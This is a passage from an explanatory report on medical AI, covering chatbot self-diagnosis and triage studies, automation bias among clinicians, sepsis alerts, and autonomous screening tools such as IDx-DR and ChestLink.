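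Users often left out important symptoms when they talked to the models. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added to it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario.

Users also failed to pick out the right answer when the models gave it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random, so their review removed very little error.

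The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores were unrelated to real people's scores on the same scenarios.

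The study has two important limits. The participants acted out written scenarios for £2.25 each, and a person with a real headache can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now far out of date. Better models may still miss necessary information, though, if the user decides what to mention.

One remedy is to have the chatbot ask the questions, as a doctor would. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four versions interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. Questions from a standard medical checklist worked about as well as questions the model chose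 itself.

Clinicians then assessed 517 of these cases against the diagnosis the participant later reported getting from a healthcare provider. The chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses was more likely to contain the right one than lists from doctors who read the same conversation. Those doctors couldn't ask their own questions, and fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis.

Interviewing users mainly helps with the symptoms they leave out. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of conditions, so the closest comparison in the Oxford study is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. That rate fell by about half when users had to choose from the list, and nobody yet knows how much of this loss a good interview would prevent.

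### Judging urgency

For someone at home, the name of the disease often matters less than how soon to get help. Doctors call this judgment triage. Under-triage is the error of sending an urgent case home or to a later appointment, and over-triage is the error of sending a minor one to a doctor or an emergency department.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. They reported that the tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

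That figure represents 33 of 64 responses about only two illnesses, according to the supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues. Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack and five concerned early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In both, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It missed none in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across both sets, the tool missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%.

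The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours and used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. The tool repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that the test results in one version of the case, including raised carbon dioxide in the blood, pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

In borderline cases, 13.3% of the tool's recommendations shifted when the conversation included a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Most of these shifts were towards less urgent care. The tool's crisis message for suicidal users also appeared unpredictably. For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results were irrelevant to the danger.

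The test also required an unnatural kind of answer, because the tool had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models in several formats. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose a letter.

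All the free-text "misses" were recommendations to see a doctor the same day or soon after, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many included something for the patient to check first. For ketoacidosis, a typical recommendation was to measure blood sugar and ketones (the acids involved) immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated most of them safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

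So the 52% is a poor estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses in ordinary use. The replication doesn't show that the product is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it and tested the underlying kinds of model instead. Conditional advice also gives the patient more to do. A person with long-standing diabetes may follow the instructions above easily, but the Oxford participants struggled with much simpler choices.

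*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found little sign that chatbots can warn users when they are unsure. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high in every one, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a human would have caught none of them.

OpenAI has since changed the models. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company said in June that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default, performed about as well as its frontier models on OpenAI's own health evaluations. This matters for access because people who can't pay for a doctor may not pay for a better chatbot. But the Oxford results are a good reason to also ask how well people do when they use the new model.

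### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known case of physical harm after chatbot advice. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

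A man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause bromism, a condition that can include psychosis. Bromism was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. The man recovered over three weeks in hospital.

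Nobody knows exactly what the chatbot told him, because his doctors never saw the conversation. Based on the dates, they believe he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They note that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though what he read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context matters but gave no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know.

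In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition and that it trains its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. The terms would have done little to protect this man, who saw himself as running an experiment. He had studied nutrition at college, which made him confident enough to act on the answer, though he did not know enough to reject it. A pharmacist or doctor would very likely have stopped him after asking one question.

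Newer chatbots seem to handle this question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth reports that he put it to four of them in October 2026 and none repeated the mistake. He found that the remaining problem was omissions, which are harder for a patient to notice than false statements. The research review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar result from a 2026 test of six chatbots on chronic cough. They averaged about 80% accuracy but omitted significant clinical information in every case.

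One poisoning shows that this kind of harm can happen, but nobody can yet give a reliable rate of injury per million conversations. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a survey of the field, found that studies of self-diagnosis mostly asked people what they intended to do and rarely observed whether they followed the advice or went to a doctor.

### What patients gain

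The benefits are as poorly measured as the harms. The clearest is access, since a chatbot is available at night and has no waiting list, while a routine primary care visit in the United States lasts only 15 to 20 minutes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites polling that found about a quarter of US adults use AI tools for health advice. The alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine rather than a doctor, and most participants in the Oxford study chose the wrong course of action with or without an LLM.

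Some people probably also get care earlier. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with their decision not to wait. This is plausible because ChatGPT Health reliably recognised stroke in the triage test. But a single story can't show how often this happens, and families rarely publicise advice that made no difference.

The better evidence is for chatbots that prepare a patient to see a doctor, because a professional then reviews what the patient has learned. Tan and colleagues, all at Google, studied 802 adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% of people who used the specialized chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary one.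 The study compared only the two chatbots, so it can't show whether either is better than preparing without one, and it didn't measure effects on health.

Clinicians also rated some of these conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with how the patients felt, so a patient can feel well prepared after a conversation that a doctor would consider incomplete.

Google has also tested a chatbot with physicians supervising every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Patients using the chatbot at home would have nobody to make those corrections. With no stops in 98 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of such stops is about 3%.

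Chatbots have done worst at correctly reassuring patients, which could spare patients worry and save doctors' time. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of its responses about problems that the researchers considered safe to watch at home. When the patient gave symptoms and history but no test results, it recommended seeing a doctor in 61 of 64 responses. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found the same tendency. Nearly all the models caught both emergencies in every trial, but even the best one recognised less than half of the cases that needed only self-care.

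Some of this caution is reasonable. One of the "safe" problems in the ChatGPT Health test was rectal bleeding in a young adult, and many doctors would want to see that patient at least once. But if a chatbot tells nearly everyone to see a doctor, its advice does little to help a patient with a sore throat decide whether to go.

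## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of the software that advises them?

Clinicians catch some of the software's mistakes, miss others, and reject some of its good advice. They know far more medicine than most chatbot users, so hospitals usually count on them to catch its errors.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that audits computer code, summarises the two kinds of error this bias causes: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. The opposite failure is a wrong override, in which a clinician rejects correct advice.

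### Both failures in one experiment

Most experiments measure only one of these failures, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrong overrides and errors of commission. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology were given 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

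The published counts are detailed enough to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at the start:

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473, of which 6 ended wrong | 48, of which 17 ended wrong |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 61 ended wrong | 44, all of which ended wrong |

The 17 decisions at the top right are the clearest cases of automation bias, since the physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. The 61 at the bottom left are wrong overrides. These were more than three times as common because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, so physicians had more chances to reject good advice. The physicians were about equally prone to both failures, ending with a wrong answer in 35% of the cases where CORA could mislead them and 36% of those where it could have corrected them.

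### How wrong advice gets accepted

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

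Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The exact figures probably don't apply to hospitals, because the researchers invented the AI product and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. A real product that was wrong that often might quickly lose its users' trust.

Chatbots can also mislead doctors, even those trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

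The physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't lower accuracy on those cases, the gap in correct top diagnoses on the three cases with flawed advice was about 29 percentage points. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't conclude from it whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

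Workload is part of the reason a trained doctor might accept a wrong answer from software. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), treats over-reliance as a problem of how people allocate limited attention. A doctor with a full waiting room has to choose what to check, and it seems safe to skip checking a tool that has been right all morning.

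*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when outputs are harder to verify independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. This is a problem because hospitals may most want to give AI advice to staff who have no specialist nearby.

Confident wording is a less certain cause of missed mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* states that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluency plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

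The evidence about citations is better. In the dermatology experiment, physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, though, so part of the difference could arise because physicians who already find an answer convincing read its sources more generously.

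Two recent studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted the error and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 of these. Pathologists can check a suggestion against the tissue in front of them, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of the chatbot trial.

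The other study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot in real consultations. Some patients talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the researchers tested whether software could tell those specialists' notes from notes written without the chatbot. The software did little better than chance. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could adopt one wrong diagnosis in fifty without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

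### Why clinicians reject good advice

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that they are more accurate. About 75% of studies found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Expertise may therefore protect doctors from wrong advice partly by making them harder to persuade, even when the advice is right.

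Doctors often have good reasons to doubt the software. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how users perceive diagnosis with language models, attributes much of physicians' scepticism to being unable to see how the evidence led to the conclusion. It found that in high-risk situations they are unlikely to accept a conclusion without a transparent justification. When an unexplained diagnosis contradicts the doctor's own, the doctor has little basis for judging which is correct, even if the software is right more often on average. The doctor may also have information the software lacks, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week.

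Doctors therefore need more than permission to reject advice well. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an ethics essay from the University of Tübingen, lists three conditions for a real decision: enough information about the tool and its output, the competence to combine that output with other evidence, and the freedom to deviate from it for good reason. A hospital could undermine the third condition without banning overrides, for instance by asking doctors to justify every disagreement in writing but never their agreement. The essay also argues that this freedom exists for the patient's benefit. On that view, a doctor has no claim to keep overriding a tool whose use would clearly leave patients better off.

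False alarms are another common reason for rejecting advice. After enough of them, staff start to dismiss warnings without reading them properly, which is known as *alert fatigue*.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis alerts can cause both failures on the same ward. The best-known test of one is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It tested a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic has since revised the model, so the figures describe an old version, but they show how an alert can overload staff and still miss most patients with sepsis.

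| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The software flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and clinicians had already spotted many of these cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have made a difference for about one flagged patient in 38.

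A doctor on such a ward learns to distrust the alert. If 12% of alerts are right, the chance that the next ten are all false is about 28%, so many doctors would see such a run in their first weeks. Dismissing every alert unread would be correct 88% of the time, but it would also mean ignoring all 843 true ones. But a doctor who trusts the alert too much could be reassured when none appears for the other 1,709 patients.

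Changing the alert's threshold would reduce either missed patients or false alarms but increase the other. Only a more accurate model, or better information for the existing one, can reduce both.

Hospitals often track how many alerts their staff override, but this rate is hard to interpret by itself. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. If an alert is right 12% of the time, a doctor who made no mistakes would override it 88% of the time. To find the wrong overrides, someone has to follow up the patients whose alerts were dismissed.

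A later system, TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, got more attention from clinicians. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported that it identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In a companion study of patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomly assign which patients got prompt attention. Doctors may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

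### Clinician, machine or both

Even if clinicians make both kinds of mistake, they might still do better with the software than without it. Recent experiments have also compared clinicians using the software with the software alone, and the two comparisons give different results.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known trial of this difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

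Some of the same researchers suspected that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well, so they built a version that structured the conversation. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested it with 70 US clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's assessment before answering, and the other answered first. Both groups scored significantly higher than clinicians using conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone.

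The dermatology counts support the same conclusion. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 82.6% for the physicians after they saw its answers.

| Experiment | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (clinician first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

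The scores come from different tests, so they are useful mainly for comparisons within a row. The first row gives medians, and the 92% comes from Everett and colleagues. The dermatologists corrected about 34% of CORA's wrong answers and changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. Under the review model from earlier in the report, review at those rates reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time.

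This pattern also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over AI alone.

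The gap between AI and doctors has since widened on some tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

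As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, and simulated cases can't establish whether patients would do better. It did not test physicians working with the system, but its scores give some idea of how good a reviewer would have to be. Suppose a physician could correct 36% of the system's wrong diagnoses, the same as the share of cases that physicians solved overall. Review would then improve accuracy only if the physician changed fewer than about 7% of the system's right diagnoses to wrong ones, a demanding standard for someone who would miss most of these cases alone.

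These experiments don't justify removing doctors from hospitals. In the written cases, someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and picked out the relevant findings. MAI-DxO had to request its information, but the simulation answered every question reliably. A real patient may be confused, frightened or unconscious. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients talk to the system directly.

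The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. A clinic considering whether to buy software for its doctors should compare doctors with and without it, and those results are fairly encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In the dermatology experiment, 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

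### When software checks the clinician

Software can also check clinicians' work. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, and only red interrupts the clinician. The clinician still decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

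This is some of the best evidence that clinicians can benefit from AI in ordinary practice, because it comes from busy clinicians treating real patients. The coloured warnings also address alert fatigue, since the software interrupts only when it finds something serious. Penda had to coach its clinicians and track whether they responded to the warnings, not just install the software.

The study has weaknesses too. OpenAI helped to run it, and the reviewers judged written records, which the tool may have improved more than it improved the care. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. The study also had no group treated by AI alone, which would hardly have been possible, since someone has to examine the patient.

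Google has tested a design that keeps the physician as the reviewer but gives the AI a narrower job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues describe a chatbot that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It then drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, and a primary care physician edits and approves them before the patient sees anything. In 60 simulated consultations, the chatbot took better histories and drafted better plans than clinicians working under the same restriction. The patients were actors and the supervising physicians had time to review the drafts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how carefully a doctor would review dozens of drafts a day.

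*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a third arrangement, in which software listens and makes suggestions while the doctor is still asking questions. Advice given then can prompt the doctor to collect a missing fact, which advice on a finished case can't do. But it also comes before the doctor has formed an opinion, when a wrong suggestion may be hardest to resist. The experiment found signs of over-reliance.

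### Do the remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is for clinicians to judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But it doesn't eliminate the problem, since the dermatologists all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice may also have drawbacks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinicians who answered first scored three points lower overall, which could easily be chance, and 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. One possible reason is that they became attached to their first opinion. Another is that their answers influenced the AI. The clinicians pasted them into the chatbot along with the case,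 and they seem to have affected its analysis even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This seems simple to fix. The software should record the clinician's answer and withhold it from the model until the model has finished its own, so that the second opinion is independent of the first.

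Another approach is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer or how sure it is, but explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a radiologist can check an arrow pointing at a fracture by looking at the bone, while a fluent paragraph about a rare disease may sound convincing without making the diagnosis easier to check.

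A confidence rating would help if it dropped when the AI was wrong. The psychiatric chatbots in the last section had high confidence ratings in every emergency they missed, so showing those ratings would have made matters worse. CORA's citations were a better signal. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

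Using that signal to split the work, so that CORA handled the cases it was good at and physicians handled the rest, would have barely improved accuracy. When physicians saw no supporting source, their final answers were right 65.5% of the time, about the same as CORA's. Handing them those questions would have left overall accuracy near 87.5%, where CORA already was. Splitting cases helps only if clinicians are better judges than the machine in some identifiable group of cases. Breast screening programmes have had more success with dividing the work, partly because most of their images are easy.

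Training is the solution hospitals choose most readily, but researchers have barely tested it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost accuracy when the advice was wrong. That study had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether they would have lost more without the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also lacks an untrained group. It randomly assigned access to a model among 60 physicians who had all received AI training, so it tests the effect of the model rather than the training.

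*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a more practical exercise for second-year medical students, who hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then work through a diagnosis with a chatbot. The teacher could plant wrong advice in such an exercise so that students find out how often they accept it. Hospitals could do the same with qualified staff, using old cases with known outcomes. They would also need to plant good advice that looks odd, or staff might just learn to reject the software's advice.

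## How safe is diagnosis without a clinician's reading?

A few diagnostic systems already give patients a result that no clinician has checked. Each answers one narrow question, such as whether a photograph of the eye shows damage from diabetes, and refers unclear cases to a human. Their safety depends on how many ill people they wrongly clear and what happens to the patients they refer.

### An eye test at the family doctor's

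Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, often has no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best, so American guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect the condition without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorized in any field of medicine.

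A test has four steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision.
2. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs. If they are too poor, the operator tries again, and after three failed attempts uses eye drops to widen the pupils.
3. A second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result.
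4. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back in 12 months. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* puts the wait for a result at under a minute.

The software must refer anyone whose photographs remain unusable. It is only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of retinal thickness, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software's maker funded the study, but an outside firm kept the company away from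 the software and the results until the trial ended.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy. When the researchers counted the scans as well as the photographs, the software missed 4 of 51 people whose disease threatened their sight. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

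To see what these rates mean for a clinic, we need to know how common the disease is. Midway through the trial, the researchers sought out extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Among the 500 analysed participants who joined without this extra recruitment, 97 had more than mild disease, or about 19%. So suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have it, and that everyone's photographs are usable:

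| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 174 | 74 |
| Told to return in 12 months | 26 | 726 |

The software misses 26 people, about one in 29 of those it clears, and refers 74 people needlessly. A needless referral takes up an appointment and causes some worry, but a specialist examines the eye before treating anything. The missed patients have another chance to be diagnosed in a year, if they return.

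### Patients who get no result

In the trial, the software gave no result for about 4% of people, but this share can be much higher elsewhere. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, followed 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital that did not use eye drops, and the software gave no result for a third of them. Its sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result but 52.7% among all patients.

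The second figure overstates how dangerous the software was. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, it flagged 165, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If a clinic sends everyone without a result to a specialist, the software misses only the 18, or about 6%. But the queue would be much longer, because 900 of the 1,716 patients would then need a specialist.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied why some of 875 patients at the same hospital got no result. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got one. Cataracts and age also mattered. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those without one were over 60. Operators improved with practice. One medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19%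 after a break of more than six months.

When the software disagreed with the specialist's examination, it usually rated the disease too severe. This happened in 41% of patients with a result, while the software rated the disease too mild in 4.8%. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports an even more reassuring result. Two retinal specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's findings of no retinopathy, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement at about 0.4%. However, they looked at the same photographs as the software, so they couldn't have found damage outside the picture.

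### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Most people who have a routine chest X-ray at a clinic for healthy workers have nothing wrong with their lungs. ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some of these X-rays by itself. It may report only a standard frontal X-ray of a standing adult, and only when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others, so the software never diagnoses an illness by itself.

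Hospitals introduce ChestLink gradually. According to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*, the software first runs on a hospital's old X-rays, then radiologists and Oxipit's staff check its new reports, and after that it reports alone. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes the software's use at a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which checks the health of employees and drivers. People there with a clear X-ray no longer have to wait for a radiologist's report.

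Three studies have compared the software's reports with radiologists' findings on old X-rays. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) covers Finnish primary care, and *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) covers four Danish hospitals. The third, a British study, is described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

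| | X-rays | Called normal by ChestLink | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9,579 | 1,701 | 9 potentially significant |
| Denmark | 1,529 | 130 | 10 abnormal, 1 of them critical |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | about 10,000 | 15 clinically significant |

In the Danish study, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, yet 10 of the 130 X-rays it labeled normal (8%) were abnormal. Nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray, so even a small share of missed cases made up a sizable part of the few X-rays the software cleared. A normal result is more reliable where most people are healthy, as in Kaunas.

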